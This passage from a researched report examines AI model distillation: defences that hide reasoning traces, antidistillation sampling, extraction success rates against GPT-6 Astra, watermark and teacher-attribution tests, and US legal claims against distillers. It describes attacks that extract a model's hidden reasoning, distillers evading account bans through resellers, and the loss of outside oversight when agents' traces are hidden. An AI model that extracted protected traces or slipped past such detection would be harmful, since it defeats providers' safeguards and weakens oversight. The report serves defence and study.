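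Anthropic found a similar difference in programming. According to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Both companies have an interest in showing that hidden reasoning is valuable, because they are asking customers to go without it, but their experiments agree.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, although a real developer would carry on training. In the paper's experiments, some defences that had looked effective failed once the student model went through reinforcement learning. Students trained on data that is easy to get from current APIs then improved at reasoning as much as students trained on full hidden traces.

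OpenAI's figures don't settle the disagreement. Reinforcement learning narrowed the difference between its students from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. OpenAI also did only a light round of it, and a large developer would do far more. With that much training, the student trained on summaries might catch up. Hiding the traces would then make a distiller spend more time and computing power but wouldn't prevent its model from learning the skill.

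### Answers that teach a student less

Some researchers have tried changing the teacher's text instead of hiding it. One method, antidistillation sampling, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 2025, acts on the choice of each token. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each possible next token v, it estimates how much worse the stand-in would become by training on that token. Call this estimate h(v), and the teacher's ordinary probability p(v). The provider then picks each token with a probability proportional to

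p(v) × exp(λ h(v))

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the effect. Suppose two tokens would both continue a solution sensibly, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and h is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ at 1, the chance of the second rises from 40% to 64%. A nonsensical token stays rare because p(v) is tiny, so the customer still gets a readable answer.

The provider can't raise λ very far, since honest customers receive the altered text too. It also can't be sure that text that harms the stand-in will harm the real student. Javaheri and colleagues' results pose a more basic problem for such methods. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it still reveals enough for someone to reconstruct an approximate trace. They think defences covering whole batches of requests could do better, which would favour account linking over changes to single answers.

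### The results so far

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that harvested data had fallen by 90 to 99%, based on what the company called early evidence. The measurement seems to be narrower than "the rate of distillation", the phrase used in the post's web summary. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A company could lose nearly all its access to Claude's reasoning and still collect code, records of tool use and grades.

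According to 日本時事新聞, the figure covers Anthropic's own platform, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning distillers obtain through cloud services. It also excludes extraction that Anthropic fails to notice. If distillers switched to methods that Anthropic's detectors miss, the measured amount would fall even if the real amount did not.

A campaign that used to collect 100 billion tokens of reasoning would now collect between 1 and 10 billion. Ten billion would still exceed Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's whole fine-tuning set.

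OpenAI instead measured how often attacks succeed. Six models were used to try to extract reasoning from a target model, adjusting their approach based on its responses and using only information available to an outside customer.

| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier prompts | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

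A distiller needs traces in bulk, so a success rate this low would be a serious obstacle. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in the summer sent 16,000 matching prompts in two days. If each prompt had been a separate attempt, with the success rates measured in the test for earlier prompts, the campaign would have obtained about 8,600 traces under the old defences and 32 under the new ones.

Both the model and the defences changed between the two columns, so the defences don't account for all of the improvement. The attackers were models in a company test, while people running a real campaign can spend months looking for a new approach. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its defences block legitimate requests. That makes the result harder to judge, because a system can stop more attacks by refusing more customers. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% is more useful here.

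### What honest customers pay

The classifiers most directly harm customers whose requests they wrongly block. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests stopped by any safeguard with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, to make repeated attempts expensive. In the example above, 9,990 legitimate requests would go unanswered, and under such a policy customers would still pay for them.

Developers also have to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Many programs do this for ordinary reasons, such as updating the date in the standing instructions or trimming old search results. If an edit makes the model lose its earlier reasoning, it has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. Anthropic's check on the conversation applies by default only to accounts opened since 31 August, so a developer with an older account may see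 no problem while its customers with newer accounts get errors.

Blocking distillers also loses providers revenue, because distillers pay for access. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers and calls the lost income meaningful. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that AI companies have had mixed success against misuse in general and must weigh preventing it against keeping their products easy to access. A company with fewer customers than Anthropic may weigh these differently.

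Showing less of a model's reasoning also makes AI agents harder to supervise. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes opening the logs of Anthropic's coding agent and finding an encrypted signature where he expected the model's reasoning. He writes that the full text requires an enterprise agreement, so an ordinary user can't promise anyone a complete audit trail. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that customers pay for these tokens and need them because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, though he accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable.

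Outside safety researchers have the same difficulty. To find out whether an agent planned to cheat or made a mistake, they have to work from a summary, which may omit the one sentence that shows which it was. The provider can still monitor the full traces, but hiding them makes outsiders more dependent on the provider's own account. Giving vetted researchers access to full traces would reduce this dependence without reopening the traces to every customer.

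Hiding reasoning traces could also make it harder for a student model to learn which requests its teacher refuses, though this probably matters little for developers that mostly collect code.

### Do distillers move elsewhere?

According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem of distillation. CNAS considers the problem structural, because no single company or government agency has enough information, authority and incentive to deal with it. Anthropic warns that distillers can turn to less protected models, and has urged other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences.

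Zhipu's staff allegedly moved away from Claude Fable to avoid its limits on hacking requests, not protections for reasoning traces. Even so, the move suggests that some distillers would switch to a weaker teacher if the stronger one were too much trouble.

A distiller that switches to a weaker model can learn less from it. If every leading provider protected its newest models, distillers would be left with older closed models and open-weight ones, and could still copy skills up to that level. The defences would then mainly protect the most recent few months of progress, and only while all the leading providers kept them up.

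Anthropic's and OpenAI's results cover only their own models, so they can't show how much distillation has moved to other companies' models. A rise in suspicious traffic at those companies since October would suggest that some has, but the companies that have invested least in detection are the least likely to notice it.

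## Can a finished model reveal which model taught it?

Anthropic's accusations rest on patterns in accounts and prompts that only Anthropic can inspect. Anyone can query a released model, though, so a test of the model itself would give outsiders independent evidence. Current tests often identify the right teacher from a short list if the teacher's full text is available. They are less reliable when the true teacher may not be on the list, and they can't show whether a student learned from Claude directly or from Claude's imitators.

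### Models that call themselves Claude

The evidence people cite most often is a model that gives another model's name as its own. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) took its subtitle from one such greeting by Moonshot's Kimi, "Hi, I'm Claude". Distillation could cause this, because the saved teacher answers used to train a model sometimes contain the teacher's name.

Many models sometimes misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once. A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once in 320 answers, but only about 8% of all answers were wrong.

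Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself both ChatGPT and DeepSeek when asked in Chinese which model it is. Few people would conclude from this that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek, and chatbot text on the web is a likelier source of the error. In Chinese, that text often comes from DeepSeek, so a model can learn from pretraining alone that an assistant writing Chinese is probably DeepSeek. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives a similar explanation for models that offer another provider's links or documentation as their own. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that models that misstate their maker mostly name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This pattern is consistent with either distillation or web text, because these companies' assistants are the ones people write about most and developers most want to copy.

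A wrong name is more informative when a model gives it consistently. When Kimi K2 and its successors up to K2.5 got their name wrong, they said Claude 95–100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names covered more than a dozen identities, which looks more like general confusion. The chat versions of OLMo consistently say ChatGPT, and they have a known teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that OLMo 2's fine-tuning data included answers from GPT-4o.

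Developers can also remove this evidence easily. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3, when asked who it was on 17 July, the day after its release, said Claude in four of ten runs. Three days later it said Kimi every time, and the researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. A developer could also replace the teacher's name in the data before training. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to get past such corrections with prompts designed to draw out contradictions about identity. These prompts may recover a suppressed name, but they don't show whether the model learned it from a teacher or from the web.

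The post on K3 also describes tests in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt supplied the beginning of K3's answer and K3 completed it. K3 gave dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Claude models don't use for themselves. Such names appear in API records, but also in public code that calls Claude. K3's style suggests that it did not learn from Claude. In situations that tempted a model to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, compared with 11% for K3. The researchers call their identity results "not proof of a distillation".

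### How a watermark test works

A provider can prepare better evidence by adding a watermark, which is a deliberate statistical pattern, to its model's text. In the simplest kind, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest at each step, and the model gives the favoured tokens a little extra probability. Readers are unlikely to notice, since there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence, but anyone with the key can recompute the splits and count the favoured tokens.

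If the key favours half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be favoured by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of favoured ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours. If a text has 560 favoured tokens out of 1,000 and chance predicts 500, z is 60/√250, or about 3.8. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 10,000 tests.

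A student trained on marked text learns the preference because predicting the favoured tokens lowers its loss. The tester can then run the same count on the student's text. The preference may be weak, so the test may need a lot of text. If only 51% of the student's tokens are favoured ones, z is 0.6 over 1,000 tokens but 6.3 over 100,000.

### Watermarks that survive distillation

Researchers at Meta use a method that doesn't change the model's probabilities on average. In *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the key assigns every possible next token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1. If p is the model's probability for a token, the model writes the token with the highest value of

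R^(1/p)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the key gives them secret numbers of 0.5 and 0.7. Their values are about 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes the second. Over many positions, a token with a probability of 0.6 is still chosen 60% of the time, but the chosen tokens tend to have high secret numbers, which the detector looks for. TextSeal switches randomly between two keys so that a repeated prompt doesn't always get the same answer.

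To test distillation, Sander and colleagues had a reasoning model with 14 billion weights solve 5,000 mathematics problems with the watermark on. They trained a 3-billion-weight student on the 2,352 solutions that passed their quality checks. They then gave the student each solution up to a certain token, recorded its top prediction for the next one, and looked up that prediction's secret number. Across more than a million predictions, the probability of such a strong preference arising by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. SynthID, the watermark that Google uses in Gemini, also passed to a student. Students learned arithmetic at least as well from marked solutions as from unmarked ones, so poor results didn't reveal the watermark.

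This test requires the marked training text and the student's prediction at each position, which usually means having the student's weights. A provider may have logs of the answers it sold to suspicious accounts, but it can't run the test on a model that returns only finished answers. The signal is also weak where the next token is nearly certain, because the key then has almost no influence on the choice. Code, which makes up much of what distillers collect, contains many such tokens. The experiment stopped after distillation, so it doesn't show how well the mark survives the training that a large developer would do next.

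te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, report a test that works on the student's text alone. They designed their watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. They trained three of these sub-networks to favour a secret list of tokens, then trained Llama 3 8B on 40,000 passages from each of two marked models. Their detector, set to flag 1% of innocent texts, flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts. Teacher and student came from different model families, so this signal doesn't need the shared base model on which most subliminal learning depends.

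The detector also flagged up to 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from control students, which had learned from the same teachers without the watermark. Even this small excess over the expected 1% matters when a tester pools many texts. At 1.4%, 10,000 texts would produce 140 flags where the tester expects 100. The formula above, with γ at 0.01, then gives a z of 4.0 for a student trained without the watermark. These rates are the highest from several runs, so part of the excess may be chance, but te Lintelo and colleagues recommend including unmarked students when setting the threshold.

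Rewriting can weaken a watermark based on word choice. When another model paraphrased the marked models' text, detection fell to 35% for one and 57% for the other. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, instead mark how a model organises its conclusions in one field, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. The tester asks 100 questions and counts the conclusions that follow one of several secret structures. Sun and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 22 keeps the risk of wrongly flagging an unmarked model below one in 1,000. A student model passed that threshold even when only 5% of its distillation data came from the marked field. The pattern also survived rewording, though the team tested only small models, with a few billion weights.

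A provider has to plant any of these marks in advance. They are no help against a developer that has already collected unmarked answers.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Without a watermark, a tester can look at how training changed the suspect model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect text from each candidate teacher and measure how well the suspect and an earlier version of it predict that text. Each candidate's score is

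score = loss under the earlier version − loss under the suspect

where the loss is the average per token. Suppose teacher A's text has a loss of 1.20 under the earlier version and 0.90 under the suspect, and teacher B's has 0.80 and 0.75. The suspect predicts B's text better, but B's text was easy from the start. A's score is 0.30 and B's is 0.05, so A is the likelier teacher.

The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 small students that Rawat and colleagues trained. Using the suspect model's loss alone identified the teacher for only two of them. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models known to have learned from it. As few as 32 training examples left a recognisable trace in one student.

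These successes depended on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the test failed to identify the teacher for any of the seven models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning, which makes the test much less useful for the teachers at the centre of the current accusations. The test also did badly when a teacher had followed unusual formatting instructions, correctly identifying the teacher for two of four students.

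Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than choosing the best match, because it requires a threshold. The threshold that worked best on the researchers' own students was 85.5% accurate on those students but only 53.6% accurate on the released models. Setting the threshold using other students of R1 raised accuracy on the released models to 92.9%. For a teacher absent from the calibration data, accuracy was 60.5%, and the test matched five of 19 students to a wrong teacher when the real one was not among the candidates. To calibrate the test for Claude, a tester would therefore need models already known to have learned from Claude.

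One author works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. OpenAI has an interest in such a test working, but the paper reports these failures clearly.

### Grammar and response similarity

An outsider often has neither an earlier version nor the suspect's token probabilities. An older method, PoS Templates (PoS stands for parts of speech), needs only text. It replaces each word with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, and trains a classifier to recognise the sequences typical of each teacher.

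Jang and colleagues use the same sequences in their method, SCOUT, but correct for how similar the candidates are to one another. Suppose the suspect's distance from teacher A is 0.30, while the other candidates average 0.40 with a spread of 0.05. The suspect's score for A is (0.30 − 0.40)/0.05, or −2. If its distance from teacher B is 0.28, and the others average 0.30 with a spread of 0.04, its score for B is −0.5. SCOUT picks A because the suspect is unusually close to A compared with the other candidates, even though it is slightly closer to B.

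The comparison used 12 public models that other groups had built by further training R1's students. Another test used 19 new students and left the real teacher off the list of candidates, to check whether each method would wrongly accept one of those remaining.

| Method | Access to the suspect | 12 later models, maths prompts | 12 later models, conversation prompts | 19 new students detected, maths | Wrongly matched, maths |
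|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, from before distillation | Token probabilities of both versions | 12 | 0–4 | 11 | 3 |
| Earlier version, already distilled | Token probabilities of both versions | 3 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| PoS Templates | Text | 9 | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| Asking another model (Solar Pro 4) | Text | 12 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| SCOUT | Text | 12 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

The second row shows that a tester could easily miss distillation by comparing a model with the wrong earlier version. If both versions had already learned from R1, the comparison mostly shows changes made after that.

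SCOUT did best, including on students trained on conversational data, where it detected 15 of 19, again with no wrong matches. With only five prompts, it traced an average of about 11 of the 12 later models. But its designers ran this comparison. A method with a true error rate of 15% would also have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 19 independent trials. The 12 later models were an easier test than an audit of an unknown model, because the candidate list always included R1.

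SCOUT becomes much less exact when the list contains close relatives of the teacher, such as successive releases. Further fine-tuning can also hide the original teacher, so failing to find a match doesn't rule out distillation. Jang and colleagues say results like theirs should not count as conclusive evidence of how a developer trained a model.

The evidence for closed teachers is thinner. Dream-7B was trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SCOUT shows it moving closer to both during that training. This suggests that the signal can remain detectable when a model learns from more than one closed teacher. However, the researchers already knew which teachers to test for.

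If a suspect model has open weights, a tester can also search for inputs on which the model is especially confident, then compare its outputs with each teacher's. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, do this with the student's weights and access to the teacher's API. They report that accuracy improved by 20% over the best earlier method for image generators, and by more for image classifiers. They didn't test language models, so the result can't yet support a claim about Kimi or GLM.

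### Shared ancestors and indirect routes

All of these methods compare a suspect model with possible teachers, but the possible teachers have often learned from each other. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the models and datasets behind four well-documented releases. They verified 1,060 dependencies in public documents, with chains up to eight steps long. Some of these dependencies were unknown even to the developers.

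The main paper on DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its training data as coming from OpenAI models. The appendix mentions further examples from ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. A test that matched DR Tulu to Claude could therefore be right about Claude's influence even if DR Tulu's developers never queried Claude for training data. The count of dependencies also covers only what developers disclosed, so the real number is probably higher.

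Rawat and colleagues' method for identifying a model's teachers ranked DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ as the likeliest teachers of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The ranking could mean that OpenAI distilled its Chinese competitors, but a shared ancestor could also explain the match. The method gave some signs that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or from QwQ, and o1 is an obvious possible teacher for gpt-oss. The method also underestimates o1's influence because o1's reasoning is hidden. The only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was GPT-2 XL, from 2019, which is too old to be a good reference. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary.

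Indirect routes can weaken an accurate test. Suppose that of 1,000 models, 200 learned directly from Claude, 300 learned from an open model that had copied Claude, and 500 did neither. If a test matches 95% of the first group to Claude, 60% of the second and 2% of the third, only half of the 380 models it matches will have learned directly from Claude.

| How the model was trained | Models | Matches to Claude |
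|---|---|---|
| Directly on Claude's answers | 200 | 190 |
| On a model that had copied Claude | 300 | 180 |
| Neither | 500 | 10 |

A match would mean a 97% chance that Claude had influenced the model in some way, but only a 50% chance that its developer had trained it on Claude's answers. Adding the intermediate models to the list of candidates might distinguish direct training from indirect influence, but SCOUT is less exact when the list includes close relatives. Release dates can help rule out teachers that didn't exist yet when the model was trained, although a developer might have started training on a teacher's answers before the teacher's public release.

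A match to a watermark's secret key is hard to explain by habits common to many models or by ordinary web text about Claude. But it doesn't prove that the suspect model's developer queried the provider. The developer may have bought watermarked transcripts from a reseller or downloaded a dataset that contained them.

### What a journalist, a regulator or a court could prove

With present methods, a journalist could responsibly report that a model resembles Claude more than comparable models do. The test behind that claim would need control models, several phrasings and languages, and a record of the date and service used, since K3's answers changed within three days. A screenshot of a model calling itself Claude isn't enough to report that its developer distilled Claude. Even strong similarity supports only a claim of resemblance or likely influence, unless documents or people inside the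 company confirm the training.

A regulator could use the same result as a reason to investigate. If it has the power to demand records, it can get what outside testers lack, including the model from before the suspected distillation, token probabilities, and the training data. It could also have control students trained to measure the false-alarm rate for the particular teacher. This might be enough to conclude that a developer used a teacher's text, but concluding that the developer obtained the text without permission would still require evidence about the accounts or the purchase.

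Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the example above, a match alone leaves the probability of direct training at 50%, just short of that standard. Suppose the provider also has payment records linking suspicious accounts to the developer, and such records are ten times as likely to exist if the developer trained on Claude directly. The probability then rises to about 91%. A watermark detected using the provider's secret key and properly tested controls could strengthen the case further. Similarity tests alone fall well short of the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has measured their error rates on large commercial models with known training histories.

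## Are bans on training on outputs legally enforceable?

A provider can enforce its ban on distillation by closing accounts, and it has a reasonable contract claim against a customer who accepted its terms. Its position is much weaker against a developer who got the same answers from somebody else, because it probably owns no rights in the answers. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no AI company had yet sought damages or a court order over such terms. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026. The best guide to how an American court would rule is therefore cases about other material, such as song lyrics and social media posts.

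### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover consumers, and a separate agreement covers businesses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* apply to companies and developers who build on Claude and Gemini. Meta put a similar ban on training on outputs in the licence for its open-weight Llama 3.

| Terms | What they ban | Exceptions |
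|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers, January 2026 | Using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | None |
| OpenAI, businesses, May 2025 | Using outputs to develop competing AI models | Classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute or sell; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, businesses, June 2025 | Accessing Claude to build a competing product or "to train competing AI models" | Anthropic's express approval |
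| Google, Gemini API | Using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" | None in this clause |
| Meta, Llama 3, April 2024 | Using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models | Llama 3 and its derivatives |

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version of OpenAI's business agreement, in force since January 2026. AsiaOne reported in November that OpenAI's terms still include a ban with exceptions. Google's terms still bar customers from developing competing models, according to ConductAtlas's 2026 copy. Buying through a cloud platform doesn't avoid the ban, since Anthropic has used the same clause for customers of Amazon's Bedrock.

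The differences in wording could decide a case. OpenAI restricts what a customer does with the outputs, whereas Anthropic restricts the purpose for which a customer uses Claude. Suppose a company uses Claude to write code for its own website and decides a year later to train a model on that code. The company could argue that it never accessed Claude to train a competitor. That argument would fail under OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's ban is wider in other ways, since it covers competing products of any kind and forbids helping anyone else to break it.

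### What open-weight licences allow

DeepSeek released R1 under the very permissive MIT licence and stated that others could distil it. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Developers who want to distil a model without legal risk can therefore choose an open-weight one, although that model may itself have been trained on a closed model's outputs.

Other licences allow training on outputs under certain conditions. Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three months after releasing Llama 3. Anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must instead give it a name beginning with "Llama". Google's 2024 terms for its open-weight Gemma models treat a student trained to imitate Gemma as a derivative, so anyone who distributes the student must pass on Google's list of prohibited uses.

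Henderson and Lemley doubt that conditions like these bind anyone who simply downloads a model. An open-source licence normally works because using the software without permission would infringe copyright. They think model weights probably have no copyright, since they are functional and set by an automated process. If so, a user who breaks the conditions doesn't infringe copyright. People also regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing, so many users never see the original terms.

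### Breach of contract

The provider's most direct claim is for breach of contract. American courts usually enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but usually not terms that are only linked somewhere on a website. Sign-up pages that mention the terms next to the button fall in between, as a federal appeals court held in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* in 2025. A company that opens an API account has normally agreed to the terms, even if it gave a false name.

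Proving who agreed to the terms is harder. When a reseller opened the account, the reseller is the customer, and the provider has to show that the reseller acted for the developer. Most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes went through resellers.

Winning might also bring in very little money. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100,000 in a year and trains a model that takes $20 million of sales from Claude. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages on either side to the previous 12 months' fees, so it could recover at most $100,000. OpenAI's business agreement lifts its limits for wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate distillation. Both companies can also ask a court to order a customer to stop, but such an order would have little effect on a developer in China that does no business in the United States.

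The ban may also conflict with competition law. A company can generally choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it makes them promise not to compete. Henderson and Lemley note that California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms and most of Anthropic's, voids non-compete agreements. This somewhat overstates the risk to providers, because the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses are unlawful only if they harm competition on balance. A ban from a provider with several strong rivals might pass that test.

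### Copyright in machine-written text

Copyright would protect outputs better than a contract because it binds everyone, but American law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user chooses what to ask for but doesn't control how the machine expresses it. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine can't be an author. Anthropic's engineers have even less influence than the user over the wording of any one answer, so they are poor candidates for authorship too.

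OpenAI and Anthropic also assign their interest in an output, "if any", to the customer. Anthropic does this only if the customer obeys its terms, so it may keep any rights in the outputs a distiller uses, though such rights probably don't exist.

A related law forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works. It probably doesn't apply to encrypted reasoning traces, because a model wrote those as well and copyright is unlikely to cover them.

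### Can copyright law cancel the contract?

In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training and feedback. Without copyright, providers depend on contracts to keep others from learning from their models. But federal copyright law overrides state law, including contract law, when the state law creates a right equivalent to copyright. This rule, called pre-emption, can apply even to material that has no copyright, because Congress left some things free for everyone to copy.

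American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court let the seller of a telephone database on disc enforce a contractual ban on commercial use. It reasoned that contract rights differ from copyright because they bind only people who agree to them. Courts that follow this reasoning would probably uphold a contractual ban on distillation.

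In *Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in violation of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation, since a company sells access to text it doesn't own and tries to control what others make from it.

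Judge William Alsup took a broader approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which involved a company that scraped and sold public posts from X. He ruled that X was using its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the real one and would deny people fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. *Contractual Override* (2025) points out that the Copyright Act makes an owner's exclusive rights subject to exceptions such as fair use. If a provider could remove that exception by contract, it would have more control over text it doesn't own than copyright owners have over their own work.

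Providers can argue that training is a use of the text, not just a way of copying it, and a contract that controls use is easier to distinguish from copyright. Alsup also said he wasn't considering contracts negotiated between two sophisticated companies, so a ban in a signed deal would be safer than one in standard terms.

The position in California is unsettled and may stay that way, because OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, which sets no precedent. A provider that goes to court also risks a ruling that weakens every provider's terms. Pre-emption only removes claims under state law, so it wouldn't stop a federal agency. Henderson and Lemley report that Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, in 2025 accused DeepSeek of competing unfairly by training on OpenAI's outputs.

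### Trade secrets

At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side said it was open to acting in cases where it did, but made no firm commitment. If outputs have no copyright, a claim of theft would have to rest mainly on trade secrets.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights and training methods can qualify, but an answer sold to a customer who is free to publish it usually can't. Federal law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. A distiller that bought the answers under its own name would rely on this rule.

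Using false accounts weakens that defence, because the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court also held that using a bot to take a large part of an insurance-quote database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could request a single quote. A provider could similarly argue that millions of systematically collected answers reveal a model's abilities.

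Providers would have a stronger case over hidden reasoning than over ordinary answers, since Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt it and withhold it from customers. The closest lawsuit is one that OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, filed against its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025, alleging that someone at Pathway had posed as a medical professional to extract the chatbot's confidential instructions. The complaint combined trade secret, breach of terms and computer misuse claims, and a provider suing over reasoning traces would probably make the same ones.

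### Computer misuse and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Companies once used it against people who broke a website's terms, but the Supreme Court ended most of that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court held that someone who is allowed to use a system doesn't violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to violate the Act.

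A developer that returns after its accounts are banned is in a worse legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, and the court found that it no longer had authorisation to access Facebook's computers. Anthropic's bans on whole pools of accounts could also end a developer's authorisation, if Anthropic can show that the developer knew of them.

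Fraud law may fit the false accounts even better. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that tricking someone into a transaction can be criminal fraud even without an intention to cause a loss, so distillers may not be able to defend themselves by saying they paid the normal price. Prosecutors would still have to show that access to a model counts as property. Some resellers use stolen payment details, which makes the case against them easier.

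A civil fraud claim could also be worth more than a contract claim. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that companies can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract but not for deliberate wrongs such as fraud. Anthropic's cap of 12 months' fees therefore probably wouldn't protect a customer who had lied to get an account. However, all these claims depend on how the developer got access, so they don't make training on the answers unlawful in itself.

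### A stranger trains on published answers

Suppose a tutoring company pays for Claude to write 50,000 worked programming solutions for its website, then publishes them as a free dataset. A developer with no Anthropic account downloads the dataset and trains a competing model on it.

| Claim by Anthropic | Against the tutoring company | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Weak, unless it published the answers to help a competitor | None, because the developer never agreed to the terms |
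| Copyright | None, because any rights belong to the tutoring company | None |
| Trade secrets | Very weak, because the customer may disclose its own outputs | Very weak, because the answers are public |
| Computer misuse | None, because it had permission to use Claude | None, because it never used Anthropic's systems |

The tutoring company might have a copyright claim over explanations its staff wrote, but not over Claude's text. A ban might not apply to the developer even if it opened an account. OpenAI's business agreement, for example, defines outputs as responses to the customer's own inputs and excludes responses generated for other users, so on a natural reading its ban doesn't cover answers a customer finds online.

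The result changes if the developer paid the tutoring company to collect the answers. The tutoring company would then breach Anthropic's ban on helping competitors, and Anthropic could sue the developer for causing that breach, though pre-emption might defeat that claim too. A provider can also forbid customers from publishing outputs. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar customers from disclosing outputs to third parties, but exempt listed products, including Gemini 3 Flash. A general ban on disclosure would make most models useless for writing anything meant for others to read.

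### Permission to train, and its conditions

Some customers already have an output licence, which is permission to train a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI grants one for fine-tuning its own models, and Amazon grants one with its distillation service. Anthropic's terms allow individual approval but don't set out how a customer gets it or what Anthropic would ask for in return. Apple reportedly negotiated its own arrangement with Google for Gemini.

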